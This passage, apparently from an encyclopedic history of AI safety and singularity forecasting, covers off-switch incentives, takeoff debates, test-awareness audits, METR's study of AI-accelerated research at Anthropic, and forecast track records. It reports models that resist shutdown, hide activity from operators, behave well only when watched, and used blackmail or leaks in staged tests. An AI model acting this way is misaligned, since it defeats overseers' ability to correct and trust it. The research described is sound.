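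### The mathematics of ideal agents

In the following decade, researchers tried to make these worries precise. Burden and colleagues describe how these researchers borrowed decision theory's model of a rational agent, in which the agent scores every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips and turns the Earth into a factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown doesn't fix this, because the AI can never be quite sure that it has counted correctly. Every recount makes it slightly surer, so it has a reason to turn the Earth into a machine for counting paperclips. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would share some aims, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. An AI would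 refuse a new goal for the same reason that a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of self-improving agents. Such an AI might make a million changes to its own code. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the probability of its goals surviving all of them would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the chance of error per change would have to fall to about one in a hundred million. Programmers can't establish that level of reliability by testing, so MIRI's researchers looked for proofs.

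MIRI's researchers soon met an obstacle in mathematical logic. If an AI approves a successor that acts only when it can prove the action is safe, the AI must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than its parent. The researchers found partial workarounds, and in 2016 they published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

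Nate Soares and colleagues studied the more practical question of whether a designer could give an agent an off switch. Say the agent scores 10 for finishing its task. If a shutdown scores less than 10, the agent has a reason to stop people using the switch, and if a shutdown scores more, it has a reason to make them use it. Setting the shutdown score at exactly 10 balances these incentives, but it can give the agent a reason to gamble. Suppose a gamble scores 20 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 10, which is no better than the safe plan. If the agent can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, it will score 20 or 10 instead, an average of 15, so it gambles.

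The argument about the off switch assumes that the agent maximises a fixed score, but it does not require a fast takeoff or a seed AI. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously maximise a fixed score, and it is unclear how far a more intelligent machine would.

### Takeoff in days or in years

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed of takeoff on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in late 2008. MIRI published the exchange, a live debate from 2011 and some later material as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for a sudden intelligence explosion in a single place. Both men thought machines would eventually surpass people. Hanson expected the change to begin with software copies of human brains, which would be cheap to duplicate and would transform the economy, while Yudkowsky expected one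 AI to improve itself until it could take over the world.

Hanson later summarized his position in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In a foom, he wrote, a small team makes a big improvement to its AI, which helps the team find more improvements, while everyone else advances much less. Within hours to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at innovation or theft. Hanson argued that one initially tiny project has to outrun all the others, including those with similar AIs, so it is not enough for machines to become very intelligent or for a world full of them to progress very fast.

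If that is unlikely, Hanson saw little reason for outsiders to work on AI safety yet. Companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, and people keep them mostly in check through law, competition, social norms and politics. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he added that researchers will understand the problem better later, and that money spent now will not be available then. The comparison with companies is weak because a company consists of people, who may refuse an order or report a crime, whereas an AI that can copy itself needs no human staff.

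The speed of takeoff determines what kind of research is worth doing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first design for an advanced AI contains 20 serious flaws, and that researchers need three months to build a version, test it, and find and repair half of the remaining flaws. If takeoff lasts ten days, they can't complete even one round, so all 20 flaws end up in the superintelligence, and the only useful work is what they do on paper beforehand. If takeoff lasts four years, they have time for 16 rounds, which would leave 20/2¹⁶, or about 0.0003 flaws on average. Experiments on real systems then look far more useful than proofs about systems that don't exist yet.

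But suppose one of the 20 flaws stays invisible until the AI is powerful enough to resist correction, perhaps because the AI behaves well as long as people can still change it. Tests on weaker versions would not find this flaw, so it would still be there after 16 rounds. A slow takeoff makes experiments worthwhile, but researchers still need theory unless weak systems go wrong in the same ways as strong ones. Much of the disagreement between AI safety researchers today is about how often the failures match.

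Paul Christiano later took up the case for a gradual takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world's output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas doubling at 3% a year takes more than 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years. People who say they expect a slow takeoff may therefore disagree about its length by a factor of ten or more.

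Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of any machine is easier to build than the machine itself and would usually have almost as much effect. He concludes that a very powerful AI will already be changing the world drastically before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. The obvious counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has a brain much like a human's but has had almost none of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano replied that chimpanzees did not evolve to be useful, whereas companies will try to make each AI as useful as they can.

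Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) continued the argument in an online exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that every breakthrough has forerunners but denied that they have proportionate effects. He argued that a nuclear pile that is almost critical produces very little power. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act, even though the difference in ability may be small. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone, partly because regulators would hold up the useful applications of weaker systems.

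This prediction is hard to test in advance because smooth progress up to the last moment fits both views. Progress towards human-level AI has so far looked more like what Christiano expected. Language models improved over years, several companies built comparable ones, and researchers could experiment on each generation. Hanson was right that no small team would suddenly gain an overwhelming lead, but he was wrong about brain emulation, which has advanced far less than machine learning. This evidence doesn't settle how fast AI will improve once it does most AI research.

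A gradual takeoff may also leave too little time to prepare. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Many people need more than four years to train as researchers. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, cites Christiano as someone who thinks a foom is fairly unlikely but still considers alignment urgent. Hanson's case for waiting was a good answer to Yudkowsky in 2008, but it is much weaker against Christiano. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, in 2022, Hanson complained that nobody in the field seemed to have engaged with him for years.

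### From proofs to experiments

After 2012, deep learning gave researchers real systems to worry about. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which says little about superintelligence and illustrates its problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It has to treat a stray mobile phone differently from a sweet wrapper without asking its owner about every object on the floor. It should experiment with mopping, but without putting a wet mop in an electric socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

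Like Yudkowsky's AI that covers the solar system with smiling faces, the robot that hides the mess satisfies its measure of success without achieving the intended purpose. But a graduate student could reproduce the robot's fault in a week, publish the result and try a remedy, without believing in an intelligence explosion. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. It made AI safety respectable work for people who trained neural networks, who soon far outnumbered the mathematicians willing to study ideal agents.

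The method of training models on human judgements, which Christiano and others introduced in 2017, came out of this work. It is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. They cannot do so when the answer is too difficult for them to check, which turned the old concern with superintelligence into a practical question about supervision. In one proposal, two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge, who may be able to spot the losing side without knowing enough to answer the question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe a way to test such proposals on present-day models. Researchers choose a subject, such as medicine, in which a model is more capable than its supervisor but less capable than a doctor. The supervisor tries to get good answers out of the model, and the doctor marks them.

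Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a neural network, which matters if its behaviour might be misleading. Olah and his colleagues published an early programme for this in 2020. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it without telling them what it was. Evaluators test whether models can do dangerous things, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into a network, and whether they try to deceive the people in charge of them.

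MIRI took little part in this. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, it announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. This made it hard for outsiders to judge its progress. In 2024 MIRI, which had set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence, turned from technical research to communications and policy, and it now asks governments to prevent anyone from building one. It changed course because it had concluded that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time, not because it had solved its main problems or found them pointless.

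A data set from July 2026 gives a rough measure of the field's change of direction. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, sorted by kind of work. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes ideal agents, forecasting and philosophical work on humanity's future, fell from 67% of the entries for 2005–2013 to 6% for 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%.

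The change is real, but the percentages exaggerate the decline of theory. Theory made up 67% of the nine entries in the first period and 6% of the 82 in the last, excluding those about money. The number of theoretical entries therefore only fell from six to about five, while the rest of the field grew. The counts also depend on the compiler, who searched the recent years far more thoroughly than the early ones. The data set also dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years too late. It begins in that year, so it leaves out both *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

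The compiler also compared grants with the number of research papers and found large mismatches. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its roughly $1 million in listed grants would predict, while governance had fewer than its funding would predict. Evaluations had no listed grants before 2024 and then received about $97 million, nearly all of it within two years and most of it from governments. The gap for interpretability is partly due to the method, because AI companies fund much of this research themselves and the compiler counted investments separately, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Still, the figures suggest that donors choose the field's problems less directly than they did when a few of them supported one institute.

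### Which assumptions survive

Researchers have largely abandoned the hand-built seed AI. Companies now train models on enormous amounts of data, and nobody writes the resulting goals down as a formula, so there is no obvious way to apply a proof that a formula will stay the same. Yudkowsky's belief that more computing power would not help with Friendliness has also held up poorly, because larger models turned out to be much better at understanding what people mean. His 2001 distinction between understanding what people want and being reliably motivated by it has held up better, and most alignment research now deals with that gap.

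The idea that a single AI system will be decisive survives in a different form. Hardly anyone expects a few programmers in a basement to overtake the world, but many researchers and officials think the first company or country to automate AI research could gain a lead that nobody else can close. The belief that there will be no second chance survives in a milder form. The leading companies' policies of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities rest on the premise that a company can learn from most mistakes but should never make certain ones.

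Yudkowsky told designers to assume that an AI with bad intentions could hide them. For years nobody could investigate this, because no AI had intentions to hide. In 2026 Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 with a technique for turning a network's internal activity into readable text. It found signs that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, against less than 1% of ordinary use. Recognising a test doesn't mean the model is plotting, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only when somebody is checking, and in the example with 20 flaws, that flaw would survive every round.

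Recursive self-improvement is the assumption that has come back most strongly. AI companies now use their models to write software, run experiments and help train the next models, whereas the earlier idea was of a program rewriting its own code in isolation. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how much this speeds up the work. The process also requires human researchers and many chips, which slow it down and give people places to intervene. Yudkowsky had already moved towards this view in his exchange with Christiano, where he imagined a company's AI first helping with other experiments and only later working on itself. The idea also entered safety plans. In 2023 OpenAI started a team that hoped to build an AI able to do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power but disbanded it within a year.

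### Neglect, or foresight?

The technical problems that singularity believers chose to study have held up fairly well, though critics can reasonably ask whether a group with such unusual expectations sent the field after the wrong ones. In 2008, machines that satisfy the letter of a goal but not its intent, resist being switched off or deceive their supervisors were thought experiments. Researchers have since produced all three in working systems. In June 2025, for instance, Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from various companies through staged scenarios, and models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid a shutdown. The results show that real models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because people who expected the behaviour designed the tests to bring it out.

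The early years of pure mathematics probably did little harm. Before 2012 there were no systems on which to study deception or oversight, and a handful of people on modest salaries took almost no resources from other research. The later emphasis on mathematics is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy made its largest grants to MIRI between 2017 and 2020, when it was already clear that the most capable systems would be neural networks and other groups had begun experiments on them.

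The early assumptions narrowed the agenda most in politics. If one small team is going to build the decisive machine in secret and in a hurry, then laws, elections and international agreements hardly matter, and the contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation with a minus sign. Bill Hibbard, an early critic who wanted democratic control of AI, complained in his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky's theory discounted politics before the singularity. The field took more than a decade to put substantial money into governance. The 2026 data set records only $0.4 million in governance grants for 2018, against $18.4 million for 2023. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that researchers treated work on bias and privacy as marginal to AI safety, although it too aims to prevent harm from AI.

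By the time ChatGPT made AI a political subject, the AI safety field had spent some twenty years on how to control a superintelligence and only about five, with very little money, on how a government might control the company building one. Singularity enthusiasts were partly responsible, because they had chosen to work on the machine's goals and leave the question of its owners for later. But few politicians would have listened to anyone about superintelligence in 2005.

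## Forecasts and announcements of the singularity, and how they have held up

Politicians in 2005 had a fair reason not to listen, because people had been promising thinking machines for decades and the predicted dates kept passing. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist before the end of the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge answered a complaint from the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He responded by naming specific years, 2005 to 2030, so that readers could hold him to them.

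### The dates so far

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI on supercomputers | By 2010 | Wrong; he moved it to 2040 in 1998 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | About 2025 | Wrong |
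| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open, and more plausible than it was |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Self-improving "seed AI" (a target) | 2005 to 2010 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

The early forecasts that missed did so even though hardware became fast enough. The forecast in Yudkowsky's 1996 letter required computers to reach 10^17 operations a second by about 2021, and the fastest supercomputer passed that mark in 2018. But the computers did not then take over the research and double their own speed at ever shorter intervals. Vinge had been more careful. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only when hardware was well beyond the power of the brain.

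Nobody knew how powerful the brain was, either. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, the smaller gap takes 15 years to close and the larger one takes 50. A forecaster who considered only hardware, and not the software it would need, could therefore have defended any year from 2007 to 2042.

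Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and their rules give each judge two hours with each contestant. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much easier version in 2025, with five-minute conversations, and judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

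In mathematics, AI has gone well past the ordinary human level. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Yet AI still can't do everything an ordinary employee does. "Human-level" is a poor target for a forecast because a machine may surpass the best specialists in one field years before it matches an average person in another, so there is no single year in which it reaches human level.

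### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to check how many came true. By his own count, his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains 108 predictions for 2009. He judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* calls scoring his predictions difficult and contentious.

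Outside volunteers graded the predictions for 2009 and found about as many right as wrong. An organiser split the same book's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited graders online. Thirty-four people returned assessments, 24 of them complete, with 3,078 judgements in all on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Judgement of the 2019 predictions | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
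| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality, including one that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

Part of the gap between 94% and these scores comes from vague wording. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the write-up of the 2009 grading, argued that unclear predictions lower Kurzweil's scores from outside graders. If they misread him, they are in effect grading a random statement about the future, and most such statements are false. Kurzweil knows what he meant and can always choose the favourable reading. The dates also affect the scores. Graders marking his predictions for 2019 had to reject his claims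 that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, though both came true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

Being half right after ten years is a good score for a futurist, and being a quarter right after twenty is not obviously a bad one. Some readers think Kurzweil gets the direction right and the timing wrong. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI for 2029. If he is always ten years early, it will arrive in 2039, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, it will arrive in 2059. But his predictions missed most badly on gadgets that people wear or touch. He also wrote in 1999 that neural networks would take up most of the world's computing by 2019, which was premature but right about the direction at a time when most AI researchers were working on something else. Applying an average delay to his AI forecast may therefore be too harsh.

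### Always about twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute had paid assistants to search books, papers and the press for predictions going back to 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but so distant that few people will come back to check.

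Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law". Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds expected the technology to arrive at about the time they would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly named the law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it holds for AI, forecasters should usually predict that AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. This weakens the popular charge that singularity believers just pick dates that would let them be saved in time, but it doesn't rule out wishful thinking, since someone who hopes to be saved might prefer a much earlier date.

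Their other well-known result, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of amateurs, was mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The error does not affect the clustering result. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five predictions, including Kurzweil's from 1999, and concluded that experts on AI are generally overconfident.

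Surveying many experts avoids relying on those who like to make predictions in public. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In separate questions, they asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could take over every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
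|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the experts' date for machines doing every task moved thirteen years earlier. The new date was 24 years away, which also falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster. The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every job, yet in 2023 the median dates for these two nearly identical events were 69 years apart.

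Recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting progress to be slower than it was. In 2023 the typical respondent thought AI was more than twenty years from solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof came three years later. He worked with Claude, so the proof isn't a clean test of what AI can do alone, but it is hard to reconcile with a forecast of more than twenty years.

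Grace's team also asked the first group how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. About 29% said likely or quite likely, 21% said about even, and 50% said unlikely or quite unlikely. So a sizable minority of AI researchers held Good's view ten years ago.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Company leaders have since stopped giving dates and started saying that the singularity is under way. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for it all his life, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history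 is here*.

Musk was the first to announce the singularity, posting in January 2026 that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reports. He repeated the claim in the summer, arguing that AI was already superhuman at many things. Hassabis has spoken more cautiously of standing in the foothills of the singularity. Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential", although his co-founder Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026.

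Most of these statements are hard to score because the speakers do not say what would make them false. Altman describes one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. This is close to Kurzweil's meaning and could be true in almost any year. The announcements look premature by Vinge's meaning, since people inside a singularity should be unable to see far ahead. Anthropic was still planning years ahead in the month Clark spoke to the IMF, when it disclosed that it expected to spend up to $114.5 billion on computing from Google through 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*.

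The leaders' specific forecasts have a mixed record. In his 2025 essay, Altman correctly predicted that 2026 would bring systems able to work out new insights. By August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Two years later, AI outperformed the best people at some tasks but still did worse than ordinary people at others.

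Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a darker tone in November 2026, days after the Riemann proof. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he asked the industry to leave its "default path". According to Common Dreams, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, did not offer to slow it down or ask the government to do so.

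### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen key staff. Mowshowitz quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

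The central measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders could not have seen all of this increase, because the estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The company's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was about 1.7.

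METR found it harder to identify the cause of the acceleration, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's rough guess was that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice. METR also said it might be overstating the effect, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where improvement may be fastest, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

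Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse.

Still, both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work twelve times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/12 of the old time, which is half when *f* is 6/11, or about 55%. If AI then did that 55% instantly, the overall speed would rise only from 2 to 2.2 times the old rate, because people would still be doing the other 45% at the old pace. Larger gains would require AI to take over work that people now do themselves.

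AI that speeds up research differs from full recursive self-improvement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life". People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing centres. A timeline in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which Claude continuously improves Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

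A single doubling also can't show which growth curve Anthropic is on. If steady progress is a straight line on the index, an intelligence explosion would be a line that keeps getting steeper. METR has seen the line steepen once. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Forecasters who follow the subject closely have lately been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, for example.

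Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a road map. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing.

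### Anthropic's own threshold

Five days after METR published, Anthropic went further in a filing for its IPO. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI research that speeds itself up, and there are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The other is two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that speedup, and the trend must seem likely to bring more acceleration.

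Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's wording changed. In October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

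The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is reasonable, since benchmarks measure existing models and a company that waits for them will always react late. But the declaration therefore rests on a forecast, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The declaration supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but adds little public evidence that the process will run away.

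### Is it marketing?

Some people understandably suspect that such talk is advertising. Heute's *KI entwickelt sich bald selbst, warnt Anthropic* argues that a technology seems more important the more dangerous it sounds, and adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares. If they are right, the warnings should be strongest when the company is addressing investors, and they should rarely harm the company.

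Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus for investors and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The company gives far more weight to "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, which it presents as the core of its business and as something it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

The warnings that remain in the prospectus are weak evidence either way. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called the worst-case language typical of technology companies going public, which use it to limit their liability. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk, so companies include such warnings as a precaution. The statements about the threshold are stronger evidence because they are specific, the company can be liable if they mislead investors, and they include the embarrassing admission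 that it had missed an earlier acceleration.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is also evidence against hype. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated what was happening. A company trying to impress people would have rounded up. But a figure below 2 also kept Anthropic under its own threshold, so the episode is weaker evidence that the company was being candid than that it wasn't exaggerating.

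Some people also feared AI before they had anything to sell. Legg was already warning about it when DeepMind was a year old and had no product. But a sincere belief can still become a sales pitch, and a better test is what people give up for it. Altman and Musk gave up nothing by making their announcements, and Wang gave up nothing by making his warning. Amodei's call for a slowdown could cost the industry a lot of money if companies acted on it, which may be why Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells them chips, opposed it. However, Anthropic has made clear that it won't slow down alone.

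Anthropic has acted on its fears to its own disadvantage at least once, when it held back the first Claude in 2022 and let OpenAI take the market. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety research. One executive explained that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Because of that change, Anthropic could declare its threshold met in November without having to stop training anything. It now plans closer monitoring, stronger security and more reports, which burden it far less than a pause would.

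## How the link with singularity enthusiasts affected scientific standing

Scientists have time to check only a fraction of the claims they hear, so they consider who makes a claim, where it appears and what else its supporters believe. For years AI safety did badly on all three. Its best-known advocate, Yudkowsky, had never attended university and published mostly on blogs and his own institute's website, and some of its keenest supporters planned to have themselves frozen when they died.

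Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much these clues should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. Someone who likes futuristic ideas in general tells him that it is. To use invented numbers, such a person would say so with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The reader should multiply his odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises his estimate to about 7%. A cautious professor might say so with a probability of only 0.3 if it were true, but 0.03 if it were false. Her statement multiplies the odds by ten, which raises his estimate from 5% to about 34%. A second professor who got the idea from the first adds very little evidence.

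By this reasoning, support from an eccentric should still make a claim slightly more credible. But AI safety's eccentric supporters hurt its standing, because researchers also had reputations to protect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

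### The panel of 2009, Mars and frozen heads

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel of well-known computer scientists and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to sort out the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

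That August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of any large-scale loss of control. AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden and rapid developments. One group of panellists wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

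The interim report does not give those reasons. It names Kurzweil as the representative of the utopian view and traces fear of the opposite outcome to popular novels and films. It does not mention Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky, though the panellists did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Readers therefore learn that experts doubted the idea and that its supporters were futurists and storytellers, but not which step of Good's argument the experts thought was wrong.

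The panel was less dismissive than its reputation suggests. It rejected predictions of a singularity but accepted a good part of the practical programme that came with them. Its members wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. They also called for machines that could explain their reasoning, and for work on malicious software that learns, before criminals built any. Much of this is now ordinary AI safety research.

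Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's deep learning project and then worked for the Chinese company Baidu, was blunter. He said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison depends on the danger being remote and slow to approach, which people who expected a fast takeoff denied. Stuart Russell replied that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

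The link gave journalists colourful material. In June 2013 British newspapers reported that Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had arranged for American companies to freeze their heads or bodies after death. A year later the magazine *Slate* published an article about Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong user's idea that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky had deleted the post and banned the topic, which added to the story's appeal. Many computer scientists first encountered the idea that an AI might resist a shutdown alongside cryonics, which has no bearing on it.

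### The search for respectable company

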